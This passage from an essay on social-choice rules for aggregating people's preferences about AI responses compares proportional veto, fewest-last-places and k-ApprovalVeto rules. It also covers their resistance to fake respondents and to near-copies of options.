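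Another of their proposals would be much easier to attack. It adds a comparison between options to the approval-weighted rule, so that whenever some options have unanimous approval, only those pass. At least one answer had unanimous approval on 175 of the 319 CoVal prompts. If two answers to a prompt have unanimous approval, one careless flag on either removes it, which brings back the weakness of maximin.

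### Electing the option with the fewest last places

Under a simpler rule, each respondent names only their least favourite option, and the option named by the fewest people wins. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) prove that, as the number of voters grows, this rule gives the worst-off voter the highest expected satisfaction of any *positional scoring rule*, meaning any rule that awards options points according to their position on each ballot.

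This is because the person who suffers most from an option nearly always ranks it last. The more people rank it last, the more likely it is that at least one of them is extremely unhappy with it.

Each fake respondent then adds one last-place vote instead of deciding the outcome alone. Suppose 1,000 honest people name option A last 150 times, B 250 times, and C, D and E 200 times each. A wins because it has the fewest last-place votes. An attacker needs 51 fake respondents to make A lose and 254 to make B win, because B wins only if A, C, D and E each get more than 250 last-place votes.

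The theorem assumes that every person's satisfaction with every option is an independent draw from the same distribution, that nobody is indifferent between two options, and that values near the bottom of the scale are reasonably common. Under these assumptions there are no minorities, because one person's view carries no information about anyone else's. Armstrong and Mattei acknowledge that independence between voters is unrealistic. When they simulated voters and options as points in space, with voters less satisfied by more distant options, the best scoring rules looked quite different. In one such setting, the Borda count did almost as well as the best rule they could find.

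The gain for the worst-off can also be tiny. If 1,000 voters have independent satisfaction levels spread evenly from 0 to 1, the unhappiest voter's expected satisfaction is about 0.0013 under A and 0.0008 under B. Both figures are close to zero because, with that many voters, someone will be very unhappy whatever wins.

### Total welfare against protection

Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, study a family of voting rules with adjustable minority protection. Each voter gives one point to each of their top $k$ options and then gets $k$ vetoes. Each veto takes a point from the voter's lowest-ranked remaining option, and an option without points drops out when the next veto reaches it.

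In the earlier example with sixty and forty people, when $k=1$, option $a$ starts with 60 points, $b$ with 40 and $c$ with none. The sixty people's vetoes use up $b$'s points, and $a$ wins. When $k=2$, $a$ starts with 60 points, $b$ with 100 and $c$ with 40. The forty people now have 80 vetoes, enough to remove $a$, and $b$ wins. When $k$ equals the number of options, the possible winners are exactly the options in the proportional veto core.

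To measure the loss in total welfare, the researchers place voters and options in a space where voters are worse off the farther they are from the winner. A rule uses only the voters' rankings, so it may miss the option with the smallest total distance from voters. The *distortion* is the winner's total distance divided by that smallest total, in the worst case. The researchers prove that it equals $2\min(k+1,m)-1$. The table applies their results to 1,000 voters and 100 options.

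| $k$ | Smallest group that can always exclude the option it ranks last | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | 3 |
| 10 | 91 | 21 |
| 50 | 20 | 101 |
| 100 | 11 | 199 |

No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. The larger figures come from contrived cases, and distortion would probably be far lower in ordinary surveys. A designer worried about fake respondents can lower $k$, but that also takes vetoes from real minorities.

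Raising $k$ protects groups rather than the single worst-off person. If an option is scored by its distance from the farthest voter, instead of its total distance from all voters, the worst-case distortion is 3 for every $k$. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave open why the extra protection doesn't lower the distortion under this measure.

### Near-copies of an option

Under these rules, a group's number of vetoes depends on how many options there are, so whoever writes the list can change how much the group can block. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people rank option X last among five options. They have one veto, which is enough to block X. If somebody replaces X with four slightly different versions, the list grows to eight options and the 300 have two vetoes, so they can block only two of the four versions. Blocking all four would take 501 people. Adding copies of an option that everybody tolerates has the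 opposite effect. If five rewordings of such an option expand the original list to ten, the number of people needed to block X falls from 201 to 101.

Counting last places is even more sensitive to copies. If 300 people rank X last and 100 rank Y last, Y beats X. But if X is listed in four versions and the 300 split evenly over which is worst, each version gets only 75 last places and beats Y.

Language models can produce such variants without limit. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adapts the proportional veto to an unlimited supply of AI-generated statements. Its algorithm samples statements and respondents, and finds a statement that is very probably in the core or close to it. Blocking power then depends on how often the generator produces each kind of statement, so someone could shift the result by making the generator produce more versions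 of one position.

One remedy is to weight options by their support instead of equally. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) describes a general version of the rule that allows this. If an option's weight is its share of first choices, four versions of X split X's weight, so copying gains nothing. But people who rank X last can then block it only if they outnumber those who rank it first, so a minority can no longer block a majority's favourite. This is the $k=1$ rule, and a $k$ between 1 and the number of options gives a rule between this one and equal weighting.

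### Very small groups

A proportional veto depends on how many people object, not on how badly an option would harm them. With 1,000 respondents and 100 options, 30 people can veto two options. If 40 options would seriously harm them, at least 38 of those remain. Five people can't veto anything, even an option that would endanger their lives. Doubling everyone's veto power would lower the number of people needed to block an option from eleven to six, but six fake respondents could then block one too, and some surveys would end with no acceptable option.

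How many options a group can veto depends on the length of the list as well as the size of the group. The 49 people in 100 who badly want warnings before distressing content have no veto in a vote between always warning and never warning, so the other 51 win, as they do under the median. If the list also includes warnings for only the most distressing content, and both sides rank that second, each side has one veto. The 49 block "never" and the 51 block "always", which leaves the compromise. A minority of 33 would need a list of at least four options to block any of them.
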